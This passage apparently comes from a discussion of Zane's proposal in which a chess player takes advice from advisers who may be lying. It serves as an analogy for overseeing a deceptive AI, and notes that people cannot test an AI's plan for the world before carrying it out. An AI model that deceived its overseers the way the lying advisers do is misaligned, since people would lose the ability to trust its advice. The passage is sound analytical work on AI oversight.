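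A commenter on Zane's original proposal suggested making the liars harmless by having the advisers play the position out against each other on each turn, with the player copying whoever won. A liar could win only by finding good moves, so the player would get good advice either way. Zane ruled this out because people cannot test an AI's plan for the world before carrying it out. Ordinary chess players who consult engines can play a position out before choosing a move.
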